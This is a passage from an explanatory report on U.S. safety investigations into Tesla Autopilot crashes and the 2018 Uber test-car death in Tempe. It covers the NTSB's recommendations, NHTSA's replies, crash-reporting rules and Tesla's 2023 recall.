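A steel crash cushion, or attenuator, protected the end of the barrier. It was designed to telescope on impact and slow a car gradually, but it had already collapsed when Huang hit it. NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) traced the damage to a Toyota Prius that had struck the cushion 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph. The Prius driver hit a working cushion at a higher speed than Huang did and survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of his aorta.

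The California Highway Patrol attended the Prius crash but did not tell the state transport department, Caltrans, about the damage. Caltrans workers found the damage eight days later and put out cones and a barricade. Their supervisor then had to look for a replacement cushion while short of staff and covering storm patrols. The department's rules required a repair within a week, but it did not replace the cushion until three days after Huang's death. The site had a history of such delays, and a driver had died there in November 2015, when the cushion had been out of order for more than 45 days.

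In August 2019, before issuing its final report, the board asked California's transportation agency for a plan to guarantee timely repairs (H-19-13), and by February 2020 it had rated the response acceptable. Caltrans had been slower, and in July 2019 it had still not answered the recommendations the board sent it in April 2017 after a bus hit another damaged cushion. Tesla also left a letter from the NTSB unanswered for two years.

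### How Tesla left the investigation

Tesla was initially a party to the Mountain View investigation, and its representative had signed an agreement not to release investigative information. On 27 March 2018 the company said it would share no more details until the investigation was over. Three days later it said that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands in the six seconds before impact.

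An NTSB spokesman said on 1 April that the agency was "unhappy" with the release. In a Twitter reply reproduced by Fortune (2018), Musk said that he had a lot of respect for the NTSB, but that it was "an advisory body" and NHTSA regulated cars. He also said that Tesla always released critical crash data affecting public safety immediately, and that doing otherwise would be unsafe.

Tesla and the board disagree about how Tesla's party status ended. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, wrote in a letter to Musk that he had explained the rules to him by telephone on 6 April and that Musk had wanted Tesla to remain a party. On about 10 April Tesla issued another statement, this time blaming Huang. Sumwalt objected that it was incomplete and speculated about the cause. According to the letter, NTSB (2018), he told Musk on 11 April that the board had revoked Tesla's status.

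Tesla said it had left the investigation before the NTSB removed it. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reproduced the company's full statement. Tesla wrote that it withdrew on 10 April to correct misleading claims about Autopilot, because the NTSB had threatened to remove the company if it spoke again before the 12-to-24-month process ended. It also accused the board of breaking its own rules by leaking partial information to the media, promised to complain to Congress, and cited NHTSA's figure of 40% fewer crashes as evidence for Autopilot. An earlier article, *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018), described the withdrawal as an attempt to pre-empt removal.

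Tesla had reason to object to how long it had to stay silent, since Huang's family had hired lawyers who could speak freely. Musk's safety argument is weaker, because the party rules let a manufacturer use what it learns to fix a hazard immediately. In the April statement, Tesla argued about who was to blame, and the public could not check its claims because Tesla held most of the data.

Tesla lost early access to some of the investigators' findings but became free to defend Autopilot in public, as Reuters (2018) noted. As the car's manufacturer, it still had to answer the board's requests for information, according to Truckinginfo. Tesla also remained a party to the investigations into the Culver City crash and a battery fire. The Mountain View timeline is detailed, which suggests that the board kept access to the essential data.

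An engineer who volunteers what a log entry means, or mentions a record nobody had thought to request, is harder to replace, because an investigator with a subpoena has to know what to ask for. Removal is also almost the only penalty the board can impose by itself, and it can do so only once in an investigation. The board had rarely removed anyone before. It removed an air traffic controllers' union in 2009, and the delivery company UPS and a pilots' union in 2014.

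### Delray Beach: Williston again

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit. A truck leaving a farm's private driveway slowed but did not stop at the stop sign, then crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer and went underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its 50-year-old driver, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet.

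The driver had switched on Autopilot 9.9 seconds, or about 1,000 feet, before the impact. The car stopped detecting his hands roughly two seconds later, according to the preliminary findings in Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Poland explained that the sensors could not detect the crossing trailer and that the system treated the gap beneath it as enough free space to drive through.

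The probable cause in NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* begins much like the Williston finding: the truck driver failed to yield, and the car's driver did not react because overreliance on automation had made him inattentive. The board went further than before in naming contributing factors to the fatal crash. It cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, the subject of H-17-41. It also cited NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits, which the regulator had refused to do when the board recommended it in H-17-38.

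### The recommendations of 2020

The board met to decide the Mountain View case on 25 February 2020, and drew on all four Tesla crashes. It issued nine new recommendations, none of them to Tesla, and repeated H-17-41 and H-17-42. After waiting 29 months for a reply from Tesla, it changed the company's rating on both from "Open, Await Response" to "Open, Unacceptable Response".

Four of the new recommendations, H-20-1 to H-20-4, went to NHTSA. In the second, the board asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for an unreasonable risk to safety and, if it found a defect, to make Tesla correct it. The board had tried to persuade Tesla and was now asking the agency with legal power over the company to act. The board also faulted NHTSA's investigation of the Williston crash. According to the NTSB's later summary of that finding, NHTSA had not thoroughly examined how far drivers misused Autopilot, what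 would happen if they kept using it outside its design domain, or whether the driver monitoring worked.

The other five recommendations responded to Huang's phone game as much as to the car. The board asked SAE International to work with NHTSA on performance standards for driver monitoring. It asked Apple, Google, Samsung and six other makers of portable devices to develop a function that automatically disables distracting features while a vehicle is moving. It sent two recommendations to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, on making employers deal with distracted driving. The last asked Apple, as Huang's employer, to ban staff driving for work from using devices except in emergencies. Sumwalt said at the meeting that Apple, "like most employers", had no such policy.

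### NHTSA's reply

James Owens, NHTSA's deputy administrator, answered on 22 June 2020. His letter, NHTSA (2020), covered the four new recommendations and five older ones and proposed how the board should rate each answer.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB had asked | NHTSA's answer | Rating NHTSA requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-20-1 | Test collision avoidance against roadside hardware, crossing vehicles and other common obstacles in the government's car ratings | It was researching such tests and might add them | Open, Acceptable Response |
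| H-20-2 | Evaluate Autopilot for an unreasonable risk and compel Tesla to fix any defect | It had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted | Closed, Reconsidered |
| H-20-3 | Develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE | It was doing research and had a liaison to SAE's committees | Open, Acceptable Response |
| H-20-4 | Require all new Level 2 cars to meet those standards | It would consider possible actions after the research | Open, Acceptable Response |
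| H-15-4 | Test collision avoidance at high speeds and large speed differences | It expected to finish research in 2020 and might then consider new tests | Open, Acceptable Response |
| H-17-38 | Develop a way to verify that Level 2 cars limit where and when the automation runs | It saw no practical way to do this | Closed, Reconsidered |
| H-17-37, -39 and -40 | Define, record and report data on automated driving | It was researching data recording and working with standards bodies | Open, Acceptable Response |

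NHTSA asked for an acceptable rating on seven of the nine recommendations but did not commit to carrying out any of them. The only rule Owens said the agency was drafting would change the period before an impact for which a crash recorder stores data, a change Congress had called for in 2015. The passage on recording data from driver assistance systems still contained a drafter's bracketed alternative, "[OR RESEARCHING]", after the word "evaluating". Owens did not mention the request in H-17-40 that manufacturers report how many miles their cars drove with the automation on.

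Owens responded to H-20-2 by noting that Level 2 systems, by definition, leave the driver responsible and that many other models offered similar technology. This described how the system was supposed to work, but the board had asked what happened when drivers foreseeably failed to supervise it. NHTSA itself had said in its 2016 enforcement guidance that a system that failed to account for such inattention might pose an unreasonable risk.

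NHTSA gave fuller reasons for refusing recommendation H-17-38, which it called "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". Manufacturers' systems differ in the speeds, road types, weather, light and traffic they are designed for, and they can change with a software update. Owens thought it might be impossible to write an objective and practicable standard covering every system on the market. He also pointed out that a car whose automation runs only on mapped roads is hard to test on a track.

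These objections are serious against a single test for every car and every condition, but weaker against a narrower check. NHTSA could have asked each manufacturer which types of road its system was designed for and whether the software refused to run elsewhere, then tried to activate it on a road it wasn't designed for. This check would not have covered weather or light, but it would have addressed the cross traffic common to the Williston and Delray Beach crashes.

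Owens wrote that NHTSA could still use its defect authority if it found an unreasonable risk. In February 2021 the NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur. The board rejected NHTSA's request to close H-17-38 and still rated it "Open, Unacceptable Response", the same rating it gave H-15-4, H-17-37 and H-17-39. It listed H-20-1 to H-20-4 as "Open, Initial Response Received", meaning that it had an answer but had not yet rated it. NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles.

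### The letter to Musk

Jennifer Homendy, who had succeeded Sumwalt as chair, wrote to Musk on 25 October 2021. By then Tesla was letting selected customers test software it called "Full Self-Driving" on public roads, although it was still a Level 2 system. Homendy complained that Tesla was doing this "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). She urged the company to act on both 2017 recommendations. Krisher sought comment from Tesla, which had disbanded its media relations department.

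Tesla had continued to change the product. It made the hands-on warnings more frequent (techyes, 2021) and, according to Teslarati, had recently begun using cabin cameras to judge whether drivers were watching the road. The cameras were close to what the board had wanted under H-17-42. Tesla could have described them in a letter and asked for a better rating, as the other five manufacturers had done for lesser measures. Because it did not, it is hard to tell whether the recommendations influenced the change. On H-17-41, Tesla had told the board that the driver decides where Autopilot is suitable, which left nothing to negotiate. Tesla's ratings on both recommendations were unchanged in the board's February 2021 list. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) was still calling for standardised performance requirements for automated vehicle technology.

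### Did inaction cause the later deaths?

According to techyes's paraphrase, Homendy told Musk that Tesla's failure to act had led to further crashes. In the board's February 2021 comments, Sumwalt had attributed the Delray Beach crash to Tesla's lack of safeguards and "NHTSA's inaction".

The Culver City crash happened less than four months after the board sent its letters, and the Mountain View crash less than six. Tesla could hardly have designed a better sensor and fitted it to cars already on the road in that time, least of all to a 2014 Model S. But it could have changed the software, and a shorter delay before the first warning might have roused the Culver City driver.

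Even the shorter 15-second limit in the United Nations regulation would not have produced a hands-off warning before either fatal crash. Huang's car had detected no hands on the wheel for about six seconds when it hit the barrier, and the Delray Beach car for less than eight. A camera that detected Huang looking at his phone might have warned him well before the car reached the gore. At Delray Beach, a camera could have warned the driver only in the few seconds after he switched Autopilot on, and he would still have needed time to see the truck and brake.

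Delray Beach is nevertheless the board's best case, because of H-17-41. In the almost 18 months after that recommendation, Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic, since it already had the road data. The driver would then have had to steer for himself on Highway 441, which would probably have kept his eyes on the road, though he might still have been speeding and the truck would still have pulled out. But Highway 441 has a central median, so, as at Williston, Tesla could have followed the recommendation under its own broader definition and left Autopilot available there.

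The crashes support a narrower conclusion than Homendy's. Drivers in different cars, on different kinds of road, stopped supervising Autopilot, and the steering-wheel sensor did not get them to pay attention again in time. The board had described this weakness in 2017, so by 2019 neither Tesla nor NHTSA could reasonably treat it as one man's unusual behaviour.

These crashes cannot show how often it happened, or whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, since the board picked them partly because the cars were automated. All four partial-automation crashes it investigated between May 2016 and March 2019 involved Teslas, but the five manufacturers with acceptable ratings did not necessarily have safer systems. Their customers may have driven far fewer miles with the automation on. The board also had no crash rates from before and after a safeguard to show how many deaths the safeguard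 prevented.

Tesla's figures do not settle the matter either. In its April 2018 statement, the company compared one death per 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware with one per 86 million miles for all US vehicles. The first figure includes miles driven with Autopilot switched off, and the second includes older cars without modern safety equipment. The later quarterly comparison separated driving with and without Autopilot, but people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. The NTSB had listed exposure data, such as miles driven with the automation on, among the safety issues in its Williston report. Without the reporting it had requested in H-17-40, it could not measure the harm caused by ignoring its other recommendations.

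## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe, Arizona: a company that changed course

Five days before Walter Huang's crash in Mountain View, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Unlike Huang's partly automated consumer car, this was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4 on mapped routes, but it was unfinished, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. The operator had much the same task as the driver of a Level 2 car, but she was Uber's employee and worked under its rules.

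Unlike Tesla, Uber remained a party to the NTSB's investigation throughout, and it changed its software, staffing and management before the board made any recommendations.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, report HAR-19/03) reconstructs how Uber's system interpreted her.

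| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the two predictions |
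| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and so lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with her. Uber had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

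Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, although the system did not alert her that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the system would brake firmly only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

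The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

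The only safeguard left was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced that way 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not. The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and the board considered her distraction a sign of the same complacency about automation that it had found in Tesla drivers.

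### What the board found at Uber

The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate protection against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing. The department was a party to the investigation.

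The board left the software's errors out of its probable cause. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes and faulted Uber for having too few ways to catch them. Sumwalt said that Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to Automotive Fleet's *NTSB Proposed Tightened Regulations for Autonomous Vehicle Tests*.

Uber's automated driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that a new tablet made this simple enough for the operator in the driver's seat to do alone. The change let Uber run more cars, but it removed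 a second person who could watch the road and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from it. Fortune (2019) noted that General Motors' Cruise still used two people per car.

Uber filmed each operator, but supervisors seldom checked the video unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It therefore knew that some operators had used their phones, yet the board found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

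### What Uber changed before the report

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It reviewed its own practices and commissioned an outside review, while NTSB investigators told it about the safety problems they were finding. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe.

By then the software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the system would now brake hard even when that could only soften an impact. Uber had also worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking system switched on, by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and deciding which system's commands took priority. Uber had earlier disabled the Volvo system, citing a technical conflict, which took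 at most nine months to resolve.

Uber put two people in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company set up a safety department independent of the development team, with experienced managers, and let any employee request a halt to testing. In November 2018 it published its first safety self-assessment, a report on how a developer handles safety.

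Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and calculated that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. The company ran this simulation itself, on the crash it had most reason to design for, so the result is little evidence of how the car would handle other hazards. The board concluded only that the new oversight and management plans began to address the deficiencies.

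### The recommendations and replies

The board adopted its report, with six recommendations, on 19 November 2019. Its covering letter to NHTSA (NTSB, 2019) asked for a response within 90 days of 11 December. The classifications below come from the NTSB's February 2021 comments to NHTSA, its March 2023 letter to the federal truck safety regulator (NTSB, 2023), and its web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

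| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment if they test, or intend to test, on public roads | Open, Unacceptable Response in 2021 and 2023 |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments and determine whether the safeguards are appropriate | Open, Unacceptable Response in 2021 and 2023 |
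| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require developers to apply to test, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, Await Response in 2021 and 2023 |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open, Await Response in 2021 and 2023 |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the measures recommended to Arizona | Closed, Acceptable Action, in December 2020 |
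| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish introducing a safety management system | Open, Acceptable Response in 2021; closed in April 2024 |

The request was easy for Uber to accept because the company had already begun building a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber expected to finish it by 2024, but another developer has since bought the division. The NTSB page gives the date the board closed the recommendation but not its final rating, so the closure does not show that anyone completed the system.

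The state administrators' association could also comply easily, by passing on advice that no state had to follow. A spokesman for Arizona's governor promised to review the recommendations, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*, but the board was still waiting for the state's reply more than three years later. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within eight days of the crash, but when the board adopted its report, other developers could still test there exactly as Uber had.

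#### Voluntary self-assessments

Since 2017, NHTSA had encouraged developers to publish self-assessments covering 12 areas, including how a system detects objects and what it does when it fails. By the time of the Tempe report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The assessments varied widely in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them.

James Owens, then NHTSA's acting administrator, answered within the deadline, on 6 March 2020. In his letter (NHTSA 2020), he said that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and he called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. He asked the board to rate the response acceptable, but the board rated it unacceptable.

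The lack of an agreed standard was a reasonable objection to H-19-48, because NHTSA would have had to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, but a weak objection to H-19-47, which only asked NHTSA to make developers submit the reports. Even so, a compulsory report might not have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber could truthfully have written that it banned phones and had a camera on every operator. NHTSA would have had to ask how often anyone watched the video to find the weakness.

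NHTSA did not make the self-assessments mandatory. It receives crash reports under its Standing General Order, but only after the harm has occurred. In January 2025 it proposed a national programme for evaluating automated vehicles, which would also be voluntary (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). The law firm Sidley noted that the government's spring 2025 agenda put NHTSA's work on tests of automated driving at the "pre-rule stage", with no proposed rule imminent. The three rules that NHTSA announced from the same agenda concerned existing standards for equipment such as gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lamps in automated cars without manual controls.

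### Why Uber cooperated

Uber made most of its changes about a year before the board issued its recommendations, so the recommendations cannot have caused them. The investigation probably helped, since Uber heard the investigators' concerns as they arose. But Tesla had the same opportunity during the Mountain View investigation and gave it up, which suggests that Uber was under other pressures.

Public pressure was one reason Uber changed course. Herzberg had not chosen to take part in a test, and hers was the first fatal crash involving a test car controlled by an experimental automated system. Uber expressed regret and, in a statement to FreightWaves, praised the thoroughness of the NTSB's work. Tesla also faced heavy publicity over its crashes, but it defended Autopilot and blamed Huang. Uber would have found it harder to blame the person in the driver's seat, because it had hired and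 trained her and was supposed to supervise her.

Uber may also have feared prosecution. Tempe police investigated the crash, and in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Uber had made its main changes before it knew whether it would be charged, but the threat of charges can also lead a company to say as little as possible. Car makers can face prosecution too, so this pressure is not limited to companies testing prototypes.

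Arizona's suspension explains less of Uber's change of course than it seems to, because Uber had already stopped testing a week earlier, including in places where Arizona had no authority. The suspension did prevent Uber from simply resuming in Tempe, and the company closed its operation there in May 2018. The governor could stop every Uber test car in the state with one instruction because a single company operated them all. To stop people using Autopilot, a state would have to restrict how thousands of drivers used their own cars.

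Uber's dependence on permits probably mattered more. It needed the goodwill of state officials to continue testing, whereas a company selling Level 2 cars has no pending application for a regulator to refuse. Pennsylvania issued its first testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Permits there were technically voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had obtained one, each after officials asked for more information. Uber applied too, and used two people in each car even though Pennsylvania did not require this at 25 mph.

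Uber could also afford to stop testing. Parking its 40 test cars in Tempe delayed its research but cost it no fares, because its test vehicles had not carried passengers since November 2017. It owned the cars and employed the operators, so it could fit new cameras and add a second person without asking any customer. A maker with millions of cars on the road cannot bring them all into garages overnight, and switching off their automation would take away a feature that owners had paid for. But it can change their software remotely, as Tesla did in 2016. A large fleet is therefore a better reason not to fit new cameras to old cars than to leave the automation available on roads with crossing traffic.

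## What NHTSA's power to compel achieved with Tesla

In June 2020 NHTSA told the NTSB that it had not found grounds for a defect investigation of Autopilot. NHTSA opened one 14 months later, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot. Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA could make companies report crashes as they happened and order a recall if Tesla refused to start one.

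### Compulsory crash reports

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order of June 2021 under its power to demand reports, so it did not have to write a safety standard first. The manufacturers and operators named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The period starts before the crash because a system may switch off just before impact. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it has not verified the account.

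NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025. For Level 2 cars, the deadlines changed as follows.

| Result of the crash | Deadline before the amendment | Deadline since |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died, went to hospital, or was hit while on foot, a bicycle or a motorcycle | One day | Five days |
| An airbag deployed, with none of the above | Five days | Five days |
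| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | Five days | No report required |

Companies must still report tow-away crashes of cars at Level 3 and above, and must report less serious crashes of those cars monthly. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment, unless the agency renews it.

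NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the change would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Part of the change removed only paperwork, such as monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. But a Level 2 car can hit a barrier hard enough to need towing without setting off an airbag, and companies no longer have to report that crash to NHTSA. A fall in reports after June 2025 therefore wouldn't show that the cars had become safer.

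The reports help alert NHTSA to crashes but are a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. If a car sends data to its maker after an airbag deploys, the maker will report the crash within days, while another maker may never learn of a similar crash unless the owner calls. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes. Companies also don't have to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars have travelled. In H-17-40, the NTSB had asked for reports of both crashes and miles driven with the automation on. NHTSA began requiring the crash reports nearly four years later but left out the miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calls the data "likely not comprehensive", partly because Ford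 learned of some crashes late.

The public sees less than NHTSA does because a company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name and version of the automation, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Without the last item, no one can judge whether the limits the NTSB sought in H-17-41 would have prevented a crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described a typical result. A Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla reported that its driver assistance was on, but the public version of the report omitted the details. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised the same problem with redacted filings on three more fatal crashes.

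NHTSA can fine companies that fail to report crashes, but it still has to check that they comply. In August 2025 it began an audit of Tesla after finding reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Claims Journal reported that Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists more than 120 reports that may have been late. NHTSA also told Tesla that it had received allegations of crashes, known from customers' claims, that the company might never have reported.

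### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened the Autopilot investigation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021 because Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. The earliest crash it listed was the one in Culver City in January 2018. NHTSA demanded information from Tesla and 12 other manufacturers about their Level 2 systems, and the NTSB had no comparable way to survey the industry.

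In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, for reasons given in its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The agency had examined 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways, where no other road crosses at the same level. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before impact.

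Detailed data existed for 11 of these crashes. In all 11, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds beforehand. Nine cars gave no warning about the driver's attention before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during that use of Autopilot. The drivers had mostly done what the monitoring system required of them. In 2017 the NTSB had concluded from one crash that steering-wheel torque was a poor way to measure engagement, and these 11 showed the same weakness.

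In 2017 NHTSA accepted Tesla's safeguards against misuse as sufficient, but it later wrote that driver misuse did not necessarily rule out a defect in Autopilot.

Before closing the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes by cause.

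| NHTSA's finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled the automatic steering, apparently without realising | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 | 7 |
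| The data were insufficient | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| All crashes | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its case on the 467 crashes in the first three rows, 13 of which were fatal and killed 14 people. More than half of the 510 most recent reports fell outside those rows, so a count of alleged Autopilot crashes greatly overstates how many the system's design helped to cause.

In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for at least ten seconds in 19. Of the 135 drivers whose responses NHTSA had data on, 82% either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures show that many of the crashes were avoidable, but because they come only from crashes, they cannot show how often Autopilot users stop watching the road.

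One of the fatal crashes closely resembled those in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, on a rural highway with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. The crash happened almost six years after the NTSB asked Tesla to limit where Autopilot runs.

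In other crashes, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 such cases that NHTSA studied most closely, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed lane-keeping automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

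NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that was easy to switch on and took a lot of control. It now also criticised the name Autopilot, as the NTSB's Christopher Hart had in 2017.

Even with all this evidence, NHTSA could not say how often cars crashed with Autopilot on. Tesla generally received crash data automatically only when an airbag or similar device fired, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. Even then, the data could be lost if the antenna was damaged or mobile coverage was poor. NHTSA relied instead on the circumstances of the crashes, a more defensible basis than the crash rates it had published in 2017.

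### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. Tesla decided on 5 December to issue a recall and filed it a week later. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars and states that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla added that it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and had agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation.

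A manufacturer that disputes a finding can therefore still end up fixing the product, which had not happened when Tesla disputed the NTSB's. NHTSA never had to order the recall. Both sides had reason to settle, because otherwise Tesla risked a public dispute about whether its cars were defective, and NHTSA risked delay and defeat in court. They agreed on a remedy that Tesla had proposed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a later letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy. They do not equally address the NTSB's recommendations to limit where the system runs (H-17-41) and to monitor the driver better (H-17-42).

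| Problem | Tesla's change | Effect on the NTSB's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers were unsure which functions were on | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk and, if the driver overrides the steering, cancels the cruise control as well | Addresses neither directly |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls such as lights and stop signs | Leaves H-17-41 unmet, because Autopilot still works there |
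| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Partly meets H-17-42 |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Supports H-17-42 by deterring inattention, but does not improve the sensing |
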